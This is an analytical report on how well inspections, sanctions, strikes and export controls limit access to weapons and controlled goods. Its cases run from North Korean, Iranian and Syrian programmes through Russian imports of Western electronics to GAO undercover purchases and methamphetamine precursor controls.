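The test relied on the radioactive decay of plutonium-241, which turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations in different years. The mixture of isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors. The inspectors could tell that more plutonium existed, but not whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

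American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste, which might have settled the question. The IAEA demanded access to both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. The IAEA took the matter to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

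American intelligence thought the missing plutonium might be enough for one or two bombs. If so, inspectors detected the violation too late to prevent a first bomb but early enough to prevent an arsenal. In 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how it had run the reactor. The rods held enough plutonium for several more bombs. The Clinton administration sought sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon, but Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery, and a war could have killed a huge number of people. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter opened the way to a deal that October.

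North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal postponed the dispute over the missing plutonium, but it greatly reduced how much more North Korea could produce later. In 1994 the country was building two bigger reactors of its own, which American officials estimated could eventually make enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year, but it never finished them.

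The freeze ended after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. Washington and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January 2003 and began to extract plutonium from the stored fuel rods. Its actions were public knowledge, yet the Security Council imposed no broad sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006.

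The sanctions became severe only after several more tests. In 2016 and 2017 the Council restricted and then banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and limited oil imports. North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests by September 2017. Enforcement has weakened since. Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN panel that investigated violations. By then Russia was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine. Eleven governments set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN authority.

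In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. Inspectors had found the original discrepancy within months of their first visit. The freeze was the only response that clearly reduced what North Korea could build.

### Syria's declared and undeclared chemical weapons

Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons but kept some. In August 2013 a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it had long been a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons. After threatening to bomb Syria, the United States negotiated a plan with Russia under which President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of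 chemicals.

Ships took the last of Syria's declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014, during the civil war. Facilities abroad and a specially equipped American ship destroyed them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which supervised this work, doubted from early on that Syria had declared everything. Its inspectors found traces of chemical agents that Syria had not mentioned, and Syria kept amending its declaration.

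In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible and concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. Investigators also attributed several chlorine attacks to the government. Chlorine is much harder to control than sarin, because states need it for purposes such as treating drinking water and the convention forbids only its use as a weapon.

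The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation in November 2017. The United States struck again with Britain and France in April 2018, after a chlorine attack in Douma killed 43 people. The OPCW created its own team to identify attackers, and its members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Syria faced all of Iklé's consequences short of a full war, but Assad still did not give up the chemical weapons he had kept.

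Assad fell in December 2024. Israel soon bombed sites where it said chemical weapons remained, which may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. The new Syrian authorities let OPCW inspectors return in 2025. The OPCW said then that more than 100 places might be linked to the old programme. Assad's government had declared 27 production facilities, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the OPCW's includes suspected storage and research sites. Inspectors began to visit these places, collect samples and interview people who had worked on the weapons.

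This looks like a plain failure on success, the first of the five measures of access, because Assad's forces kept and used banned weapons. But the second Syrian arsenal was probably much smaller than the first, and investigators have confirmed no later attack on the scale of Ghouta. Fear of American strikes may partly explain the absence of such attacks, and so may the loss of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

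### Iran under inspection, 2002 to 2025

An exiled opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The construction at Natanz was not in itself a clear breach. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the original rule did not normally require a state to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A stricter version, which Iran accepted in 2003, requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build.

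Once inspectors started asking questions, they found violations that did not depend on this rule, including undeclared uranium imports and enrichment experiments. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003. If the programme stopped then, the reason could have been either its recent exposure or the recent American invasion of Iraq. Iran continued to enrich uranium. The IAEA's board found it in breach in 2005, and the Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010. In 2009 Western governments exposed another enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow.

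Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, hold at most 300 kilograms of uranium gas, and fill the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

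Inspectors gained access to centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, which ordinary safeguards do not cover, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol. The IAEA confirmed in successive reports that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran slightly exceeded its heavy water limit twice in 2016 and corrected this by sending the excess abroad. On the three questions, this was the best period in Iran's record, because inspectors could see most of what mattered, they would have had months of warning, and sanctions relief gave Iran something to lose.

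The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's enrichment limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the centrifuge workshops, and that April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced and stockpiled uranium enriched to that level.

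By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. It contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it chose to, though this would not mean it had any. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the total, so there was little doubt about the amount.

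On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, this time over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The board had been asking about these for years. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

### Iran since the bombing

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Inspectors stopped work and left for their own safety. Iran then passed a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran never carried it out.

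That month UN sanctions returned through a procedure known as snapback, described in the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The drafters of the 2015 deal had foreseen that Russia or China might use a veto to protect Iran. They therefore arranged for sanctions to return automatically after a party to the deal complained, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure, and only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Snapback could restore a legal duty to punish Iran but could not make other governments carry it out, and Russia and China rejected the result as invalid.

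The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that the board passed another resolution critical of Iran on 20 November 2025, and that Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. But by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged site at least once since the bombing, except a power plant under construction, according to a report carried by PBS. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Since that attack the IAEA has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

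The IAEA's rules oblige its board to report a breach to the Security Council, but the board delayed reporting Iran for more than a year. In the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States list the meetings at which the board gave Iran more time, and argue that the extra time brought no improvement. The board voted to report Iran in September 2026, with 23 in favour, three against and eight abstentions (AFP, 2026). Russia and China voted against, and Al-Monitor (2026) notes that their vetoes make action by the Council unlikely.

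The inspectors' knowledge of Iran's uranium is now about 18 months old. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, though news reports still present it as Iran's current stock. Some of the uranium may lie under rubble, and Iran may have moved some. In March 2026 Grossi said the IAEA believed a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan. A month earlier, the agency had told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the tunnel entrance. Inspectors have not checked the material since the bombing, when they should normally have done so about 17 times by now.

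Inspectors know even less about the plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said it does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is somewhere in the tunnels.

Iran blames the attacks for its failure to resume full safeguards. Its ambassador to the IAEA argued this in November 2025 in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025), and his government has repeated it since. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". This November it pointed to the American president's public threats to strike again. The Associated Press reports that it also worried that information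 from inspections might leak, and objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow. Russia and China have backed its position. In a joint statement quoted by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV in *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026), the three countries demand an end to the attacks and threats, and credible assurances that neither will recur.

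In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments reply that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and that there is no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out. On 19 November they accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

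The Western reply is legally strong, but its assurance that inspectors could enter the sites safely does not answer Iran's main worry, which is that their findings would show an attacker where to aim. This is an unusually direct example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, because the uranium that inspectors most need to find is also the most obvious target.

However, a government preparing to make a bomb from its uranium would give the same explanation. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran instead of at the site, and Iran did not take up the offer. Even there, the drawings might have revealed the plant's location and depth. So outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether Iran is protecting its uranium from attack or preparing to use it in a weapon.

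### Whether bombing delays a weapon

Some governments use force because they expect diplomacy and sanctions to fail. The most closely studied case is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the main study of the attack's effects, uses Iraqi sources to compare Iraq's nuclear programme before and after the raid.

Before the raid, she found, Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building a bomb, but it had no dedicated weapons programme. The scientists lacked a firm plan and enough resources. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium in secret because French technicians and IAEA inspectors were watching it. After the raid, Saddam set up a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money. The bombing pushed Iraq from plutonium towards uranium enrichment, which was slower and harder, but it also made Saddam want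 the bomb more.

Her study is strong evidence that a strike can increase a government's determination, but weaker evidence that this strike brought an Iraqi bomb closer, because Saddam might have started a serious programme within a few years anyway. He was already interested in nuclear weapons and was at war with Iran. The French might also have left eventually.

Syria is a counterexample. In 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor there before it began operating. IAEA inspectors had not known about the building, and the agency later concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it. Islamic State fighters held the surrounding area for several years during the civil war, so they could have captured a working reactor. Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job* groups Syria with Iraq as a country that redoubled its efforts after an attack, but that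 description fits Iraq much better.

Petrovics also examines the question statistically, using data on states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. The study counts even a small step back from a weapon as a success and separately measures whether a policy made a programme speed up. Offers of lasting cooperation were most often followed by a step back, while coercive policies carried the greatest risk of speeding a programme up. Petrovics suggests that governments also infer from any policy how hostile their surroundings are. An attack makes a bomb more expensive to build, but it also makes the government feel that it needs one.

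The selection effect is a serious problem for this comparison because states offer cooperation to governments that seem willing to make a deal, and threaten or bomb those that do not. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), a statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers 1941 to 2000. It found that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear sites, or to consider doing so, if the two had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic and if their foreign policies diverged widely. Such a target has more reason than most countries to want a bomb, so if its nuclear program speeds up after an attack, it might have sped up anyway.

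In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found that bombing can delay a weapons programme, but that past successes do not guarantee future ones. There are few cases, and many of the attacks took place during wars, when the target had other reasons to fall behind.

The best argument for a strike is that a delay may be enough. Iraq's programme had to be held back only until Saddam invaded Kuwait and brought inspectors and sanctions on himself, and Syria's only until the civil war. A strike also forces the government to spend money on rebuilding and on digging deeper tunnels. If it expects more attacks, it may decide that a visible plant is not worth building.

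The value of the delay depends partly on what happens to inspections. Suppose a state needs one year to finish a bomb in secret, and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it during that year. If a strike stretches the work to three years but the state expels the inspectors, foreign spies might have only a 20 per cent chance of catching it each year. The chance that it escapes detection for all three years is then 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The attacker has gained two years but is no more likely to discover the bomb before it is finished.

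The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants, and rebuilding them would take time. But the Arms Control Association thinks Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived, and Iran had already done most of the work needed to bring it to weapons grade. A small hidden plant could finish enriching it if Iran has enough working centrifuges and can reach the uranium. The IAEA cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them more than four years before the strikes.

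## What trade data show about export controls on ordinary goods

No foreign inspectors check what goes into Russian missiles, but many of the parts come from abroad and pass through customs. Traders normally declare each shipment's product code, value, weight or number of items, and origin or destination. With enough of these records, economists can study the effects of an export control even when the goods still arrive.

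One pattern researchers look for in trade data is transshipment, or sending goods to their real destination through a third country. A German firm barred from selling a sensor to Russia can sell it to a trader in Hong Kong, who sends it on to Russia with or without the German firm's knowledge.

They also look at the mark-up, which is how much more a restricted buyer pays than other buyers of the same product. Middlemen charge for the longer route and the risk of punishment, and a buyer with few sellers to choose from cannot bargain hard. A mark-up near zero suggests that sellers are competing freely and the control does little. The mark-up covers only price, one of the five measures of access, and it can mislead if the buyer has switched to a better or worse product.

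### Western electronics in Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and several other governments banned many exports to Russia. They later agreed on a list of the 50 types of goods that matter most to Russian weapons makers, including computer chips and computer-controlled machine tools.

Direct sales of these goods from the sanctioning countries to Russia almost stopped. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly study by the Kyiv School of Economics, found that the value of Russia's total imports of them fell by more than half for an extended period. China's share rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to about 75 per cent.

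Russia replaced some goods much more easily than others. An earlier edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) shows that Russia used to get most of its highest-priority chips from the Netherlands. It bought about $20 million worth a month there in 2021 and $63 million that December, apparently to stockpile them before the invasion. Hong Kong then became the largest supplier, but its monthly sales have hardly replaced even the Dutch ones. Russia found bearings and optical parts more easily, in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its total imports of them have probably fallen little.

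Routes can also close quickly. India's monthly sales of one group of electronic goods to Russia never exceeded about $10 million in 2023 but reached $137 million in August 2024. That July, an American official had reportedly written to India's banking association, hinting at penalties for banks that handled such trade. By September, sales had fallen to $7 million. Some of the trade may have moved to other routes, but the episode suggests that threatening banks can reduce exports from a country that imposes no controls of its own.

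The war disrupted all of Russia's trade, so a fall in imports after February 2022 is not enough to show that controls caused it. In *Trade Sanctions* (2025), Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues compared sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion. They matched the ban lists of 35 countries with Russian customs records up to the end of 2023. The lists differed enough that one country might ban a product while another still sold it.

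Russia's direct imports of the banned goods fell by 55 per cent on average relative to other goods. Its imports of the same products from ten friendly countries, including China and Turkey, rose by 138 per cent, though from a smaller base. Imports of sanctioned products from all sources fell by 27 per cent, so the new routes made up for about half of the loss. The new supply began to appear one or two months after a ban. The control therefore caused very little delay, another of the five measures, compared with those that held up Iraq's and Libya's centrifuges for years.

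Russian records list both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it, so Egorov and colleagues could separate transshipment from substitution. Nearly all the growth in supply from friendly countries came from goods made elsewhere, and about two-thirds of it from goods made in countries that had imposed sanctions. China's large share of Russian imports therefore does not mean that Chinese parts have replaced Western ones to the same extent. They may have replaced them for some products, such as static converters, which change electric current from one form to another. China and the sanctioning countries supplied about equal shares of these in 2021, and by 2025 China supplied 95 per cent.

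### What a mark-up does to a budget

Korhonen and Simola's *From sanctions to price surges* (2025) found that the prices Russia pays other countries for sanctioned goods had risen, often drastically, even when the seller's country had no sanctions. Ma's *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (2025) reported that the median price of such goods from China rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024.

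Ma also gives the figures for ball bearings. The value of China's sales to Russia rose by 76 per cent, while the quantity fell by 13 per cent. Setting both spending and quantity at 100 in 2021 shows what happened to the price:

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 | $176 |
| Bearings received | 100 | 87 |
| Price of each bearing | $1.00 | $2.02 |
| Bearings that $100 buys | 100 | 49 |

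A buyer with a fixed budget would have bought half as many bearings. Russia bought only 13 per cent fewer because it spent much more, and it would have had to spend $202 to get all 100. Someone looking only at the value of trade would have concluded that Russia's supply was growing.

In general, if the price rises by a fraction *m*, a fixed budget buys 1/(1 + *m*) as much as before. At the median increase of 87 per cent, that is 53 per cent. Not all of the loss is due to the controls, since China's prices also rose for other customers, by 9 per cent according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). That increase alone would have left the budget able to buy 92 per cent as much. The remaining loss, from 92 to 53, is a cut of about 42 per cent. (Ma takes the 9 per cent to be the rise in what countries other than China charged Russia. That reading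 is harder to square with the median increase of 75 per cent across 14 supplying countries in Charter 97's *FT* (2025), a summary of the Financial Times' report on the study.)

Estimates of the mark-up vary widely depending on which prices are compared. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300 per cent more than China's other customers paid, or four times as much. But compared with world prices, Russia's premium across all its suppliers was below 50 per cent for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen recently. Russia also paid China a premium in 2021, before the controls, perhaps because it bought better models or smaller quantities. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on method, and do not claim that the controls caused the premium.

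Egorov and colleagues found no extra rise in the price per kilogram of sanctioned goods up to the end of 2023. They suggest that Russian buyers may have moved to cheaper or worse versions. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) also describes a shift towards lower-quality suppliers in China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, and Simola's *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (2026) cites Russian surveys in which firms often rated the substitutes as inferior. The mark-up does not measure the loss to a firm that pays the old price for a part that fails sooner.

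Even a large mark-up on a part may have little effect on weapons production if the part is a small share of the weapon's cost. A hypothetical missile might cost $1 million and contain $20,000 worth of imported chips. If the chips quadruple in price, the missile costs 6 per cent more, and a budget for 100 missiles buys 94. Machine tools are a heavier expense, but a government at war will pay a great deal for equipment it cannot do without. Russia was paying China a premium of nearly 300 per cent for computer-controlled machine tools and their components in 2025, yet this is the only group on the priority list whose imports have grown since the controls began.

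### Have the Russian controls failed?

Much of the case against the controls comes from the missiles and drones that Ukrainian investigators recover and take apart. KSE Institute's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*, a study from January 2024, found that almost all the foreign components in them came from companies based in the sanctioning countries. It also used Russian customs records to show that imports of "battlefield goods" in 2023 were only 10 per cent below their level before the sanctions. The news service bne IntelliNews, in *KSE*, concluded that Western sanctions on technology exports had "largely failed". The institute was more hopeful, because imports of other critical components were down by nearly 29 per cent.

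A Western chip in a wrecked missile shows that Russia got the chip, but not what it paid. Without a date of manufacture, the chip also does not show whether Russia bought it before 2022. Rising weapons production does not show that the controls did nothing, because the war greatly increased Russia's demand for parts and Russia might have built more weapons without the controls.

Those who think the controls have worked point to their effect on Russian firms. Egorov and colleagues found that firms which had imported soon-to-be-banned goods before the war lost about 14 per cent of their revenue relative to other firms, and competitors did not make up the difference. Firms with military contracts suffered about as much as the rest. The government did not rescue the affected firms with extra orders, and the total value of the state contracts they won fell by 31 per cent relative to other firms.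 These losses are relative, so a missile factory could have grown during the war, but less than it would have without the controls.

However, the same study supports the critics on the parts that matter most for weapons. Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of components that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified as relevant to Russian weapons production, and these imports may have risen relative to other goods. Russia's total spending on imported semiconductors roughly doubled, though higher prices could account for much of this. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) similarly found that countries that had not imposed sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply of one-third of all sanctioned products and two-thirds of the strategic ones.

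So the controls seem to have hurt Russian industry in general more than they have kept particular parts from weapons makers. We would expect this if the state and its suppliers put most of their effort into getting the few things they need most. Simola thinks the sanctions have made the war more expensive but accepts that the costs have not been high enough to stop it. Settling the dispute would take an estimate of how many missiles Russia would have built without the controls, which none of these studies provides.

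### Gaps in the customs records

In 2024 the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of the most important goods had fallen by 10 per cent, and in 2026 it put the fall at more than half. The two estimates cover different periods and lists of goods, and they also use different records. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, and the transaction records that researchers obtained unofficially are incomplete after 2023, so the newer studies rely on other countries' reported exports to Russia. Risinger and colleagues found that these reports miss a meaningful amount of trade, apparently including some from China and Hong Kong. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than the newer estimates.

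Some countries report their trade late or not at all. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent of Russia's priority goods in 2023, publishes no detailed figures, and Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024. Governments under Western pressure also have a reason to hide this trade.

Some exporters declare a false destination, such as Kazakhstan, and send the goods across Russia, where they stay. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, detected this by looking for exports that the declared destination never recorded as imports. European exporters charged only slightly more for goods sold through intermediaries, according to slides on this work from the EBRD, the development bank that employs all three. An intermediary can add a margin later, so the exporter's price may not show what the Russian buyer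 paid.

Traders can also give a banned product the code of a similar legal one, much as Khan's suppliers labelled centrifuge equipment "used machine parts". Customs officers may find it very hard to tell the two products apart. Even an accurate declaration does not show whether a chip ended up in a missile or a lift.

### Arms embargoes and share prices

Illegal arms sales are even harder to see in trade statistics, because governments treat much of the legal trade as secret too. *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* reports that when a country at war comes under an embargo, its neighbours' arms imports systematically rise. The neighbours could be passing weapons on to the embargoed country, since weapons are easier to move secretly across a land border than to ship from another continent. They might also be arming themselves because of the war next door.

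DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, looked for evidence in stock prices instead. They reasoned that insiders and well-informed investors may know about illegal sales when the public does not. If fighting suddenly worsens in a country under embargo, shares in a firm that sells there illegally should rise because it can expect more business, whereas shares in a firm that obeys the embargo should fall because it must wait longer for the embargo to end.

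The study covered eight countries under United Nations arms embargoes between 1990 and 2005, including Angola, Liberia and Yugoslavia, and identified 18 unexpected events that raised or lowered the level of fighting. For each of 153 arms makers, it measured how far the share price moved over three days beyond what its national market's movement would predict.

When fighting worsened, shares in firms headquartered in countries with little corruption fell by about 0.4 per cent, while shares in firms headquartered in more corrupt countries rose by about 0.7 per cent. The rise is consistent with illegal sales. Returns for the firms from more corrupt countries went in the predicted direction in 13 of the 18 events.

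A company's home country matters because a United Nations embargo relies on each government to police its own companies. A company risks less by breaking the embargo if officials at home take bribes or if nobody publishes details of arms exports. DellaVigna and La Ferrara found a similar gap when they sorted countries by how open their arms trade was instead of by corruption.

The gap did not appear when no embargo was in force. It should have if worsening fighting moved the two groups of shares differently for some other reason, such as the types of weapon the companies make. When DellaVigna and La Ferrara repeated the test on 396 other dates before and after the events, only one produced a gap as large.

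The fall in the first group's shares is evidence that embargoes have some effect, because a longer embargo would not hurt firms that were selling freely anyway. The old complaint about laws against carrying arms is partly right about sellers, because the embargo restrained the firms with the most to lose and left business for the others. But the buyer's access depends on how much the remaining firms could deliver and what they charged, and share prices do not measure either.

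The method also depends on investors being well informed, and it cannot distinguish a firm that sells to a warring state from one that sells to a middleman who does. DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimate that a typical firm in a more corrupt country earned between $1 million and $3 million a year from one embargoed conflict, but this rests on their guess that each event changed the demand for arms by 20 or 40 per cent. They also found 23 cases in which an individual firm's shares had reacted suspiciously at least twice in the same conflict. Fourteen of these involved firms from countries with little corruption, where most of the arms makers in the sample are based. They did not name the firms, because with so few events some of these reactions could be chance.

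## What undercover purchases and supply shocks show

Undercover investigators can observe illegal trade directly by trying to buy the goods themselves, while researchers who study customs records or share prices have to infer it. Economists come close to direct observation when they compare what buyers could get before and after a government suddenly shut down a supplier or let a law expire. Both kinds of evidence are closer to an experiment than any available evidence on states, but they concern individuals and small groups.

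### Fictitious buyers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has often tested controls by having staff pose as customers. Several tests involved radioactive material of the kind used in hospitals and on building sites. Terrorists might want this material for a "dirty bomb", which scatters it with ordinary explosives. Buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state government acting in its place.

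| Report | What GAO tried | Result | What the authorities changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two licence applications for radioactive material | One licence, in about four weeks, after which two sellers agreed to supply; GAO withdrew the other application | The NRC suspended licensing for a time and issued new criteria for visiting applicants |
| 2009 | Purchases of 12 types of export-restricted goods | GAO obtained all 12 or confirmed that it could, and sent dummy versions of some abroad undetected | None reported |
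| 2016 | Three licence applications for radioactive material | One licence, after which sellers agreed to supply; two failures | More training for officials; since 2019 they must visit every unknown applicant |
| 2017 | One application for surplus military equipment | More than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million | The Defense Department adopted all four of GAO's recommendations |
| 2022 | Three orders for radioactive material | Two sellers shipped; the third order failed | Reminders to licence holders; a stricter rule failed to pass |

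A visit from an official was the main obstacle to getting a licence. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) reports that the NRC licensed an invented company without visiting it, and that GAO dropped its other application when a state examiner said she would visit. In GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), officials visited all three invented companies. They refused two of them a licence and granted the third one after accepting GAO's assurances. Across both reports, GAO got a licence in one of the four cases where an official visited or planned to, and in the only case where no visit was planned.

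These tests covered only part of the system. The IAEA ranks radioactive material in five categories of danger, and GAO mostly tried to buy quantities in the third, which could permanently injure someone who handled them for some hours but would be unlikely to kill. Sellers must check a customer's licence with the regulator before supplying the two more dangerous categories, and GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) did not test that requirement.

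The NRC and GAO also disagree about how much harm a category 3 quantity could do. The NRC considers only prompt deaths and immediate health effects of radiation, which would be unlikely even with much larger amounts. GAO also counts deaths during an evacuation and the cost of cleaning up. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity but cost $156 million. This disagreement may help explain why the rules have changed so little. In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners split two to two on a draft rule that would have required stricter checks, and two years later they had taken no further action, according to GAO.

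One of GAO's orders in 2022 failed after a foreign seller checked GAO's licence with the state that had supposedly issued it, and the state alerted the FBI. No American rule required the check, and the seller lost a sale by making it. Because any purchase might raise an alarm like this, someone who can buy a little without being noticed may not be able to buy a lot. If each purchase had a one-in-three chance of raising an alarm, a buyer who needed only one would escape notice two times out of three, but a buyer who needed five would escape only 13 per cent of the time. Three orders are far too few to estimate the real risk.

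The export-restricted goods were easier to get. Kutz (2009), in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, explains that selling them inside the United States was legal and that sellers did not have to investigate domestic customers. The control applied when the goods left the country, and officials told GAO that they could not search every parcel and traveller. GAO bought directly from manufacturers and distributors, whereas Russian buyers often have to pay a middleman.

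GAO's undercover purchases could reveal an open route, but not how dangerous it would be for a real offender to use it, because GAO's staff did not have to fear prison. The Justice Department reported that more than 145 defendants faced charges for breaking export-control laws in the 2008 fiscal year, and seven of the items that GAO obtained had featured in criminal cases. These figures do not show how risky smuggling was, because nobody knows how many smugglers were not caught.

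Repeated tests can also show whether reforms last. In June 2006, investigators obtained about $1.1 million of sensitive equipment from two military warehouses, according to GAO's *DOD Excess Property*. GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) described how a fictitious agency had obtained $1.2 million of equipment through a programme that gives surplus to the police. The Defense Department tightened that programme, and its own investigators judged the changes effective after seven further tests.

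In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran an authorised test in which 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order DNA shipped orders that screening should have stopped. American law did not require the suppliers to screen them.

The testers all looked for weak points, so their success rates do not describe the controls as a whole. They had public money and clean records, which would have helped them pass as honest customers. But they gave up when they met resistance, and a determined criminal might not have. Their failed attempts therefore show that a check can stop one attempt, but not whether it would stop someone who kept trying.

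### A sudden shortage of ingredients

In mid-1995, the US government closed two firms thought to supply more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine in the country. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used the closures to study what happens when illegal producers suddenly lose their suppliers.

The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50 per cent and admissions for treatment by 35 per cent. Use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. The government reduced access for buyers and producers who were already breaking the law, without persuading any of them to obey it.

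The price returned to its previous level within four months. Purity, arrests, and admissions to hospital and treatment took about 18 months to return to near their previous levels. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the shock prevented four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. This benefit is real but much smaller than a 50 per cent fall might suggest. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

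The 1995 shock was more successful than most controls on drug ingredients. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 such measures and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The benefits of the effective ones lasted from a few months to seven years. Measures failed when they covered chemicals that producers were not using, when they targeted small producers, or when suppliers found new sources or routes. Most of the studies concern methamphetamine in the United States, and other events may well have affected the results of seven of the studies.

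Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) estimate in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that state limits on sales of cold medicines, which can be used to make methamphetamine, reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. But a kitchen laboratory makes very little of the drug, so closing many of them need not reduce the supply much if large producers can make up the difference.

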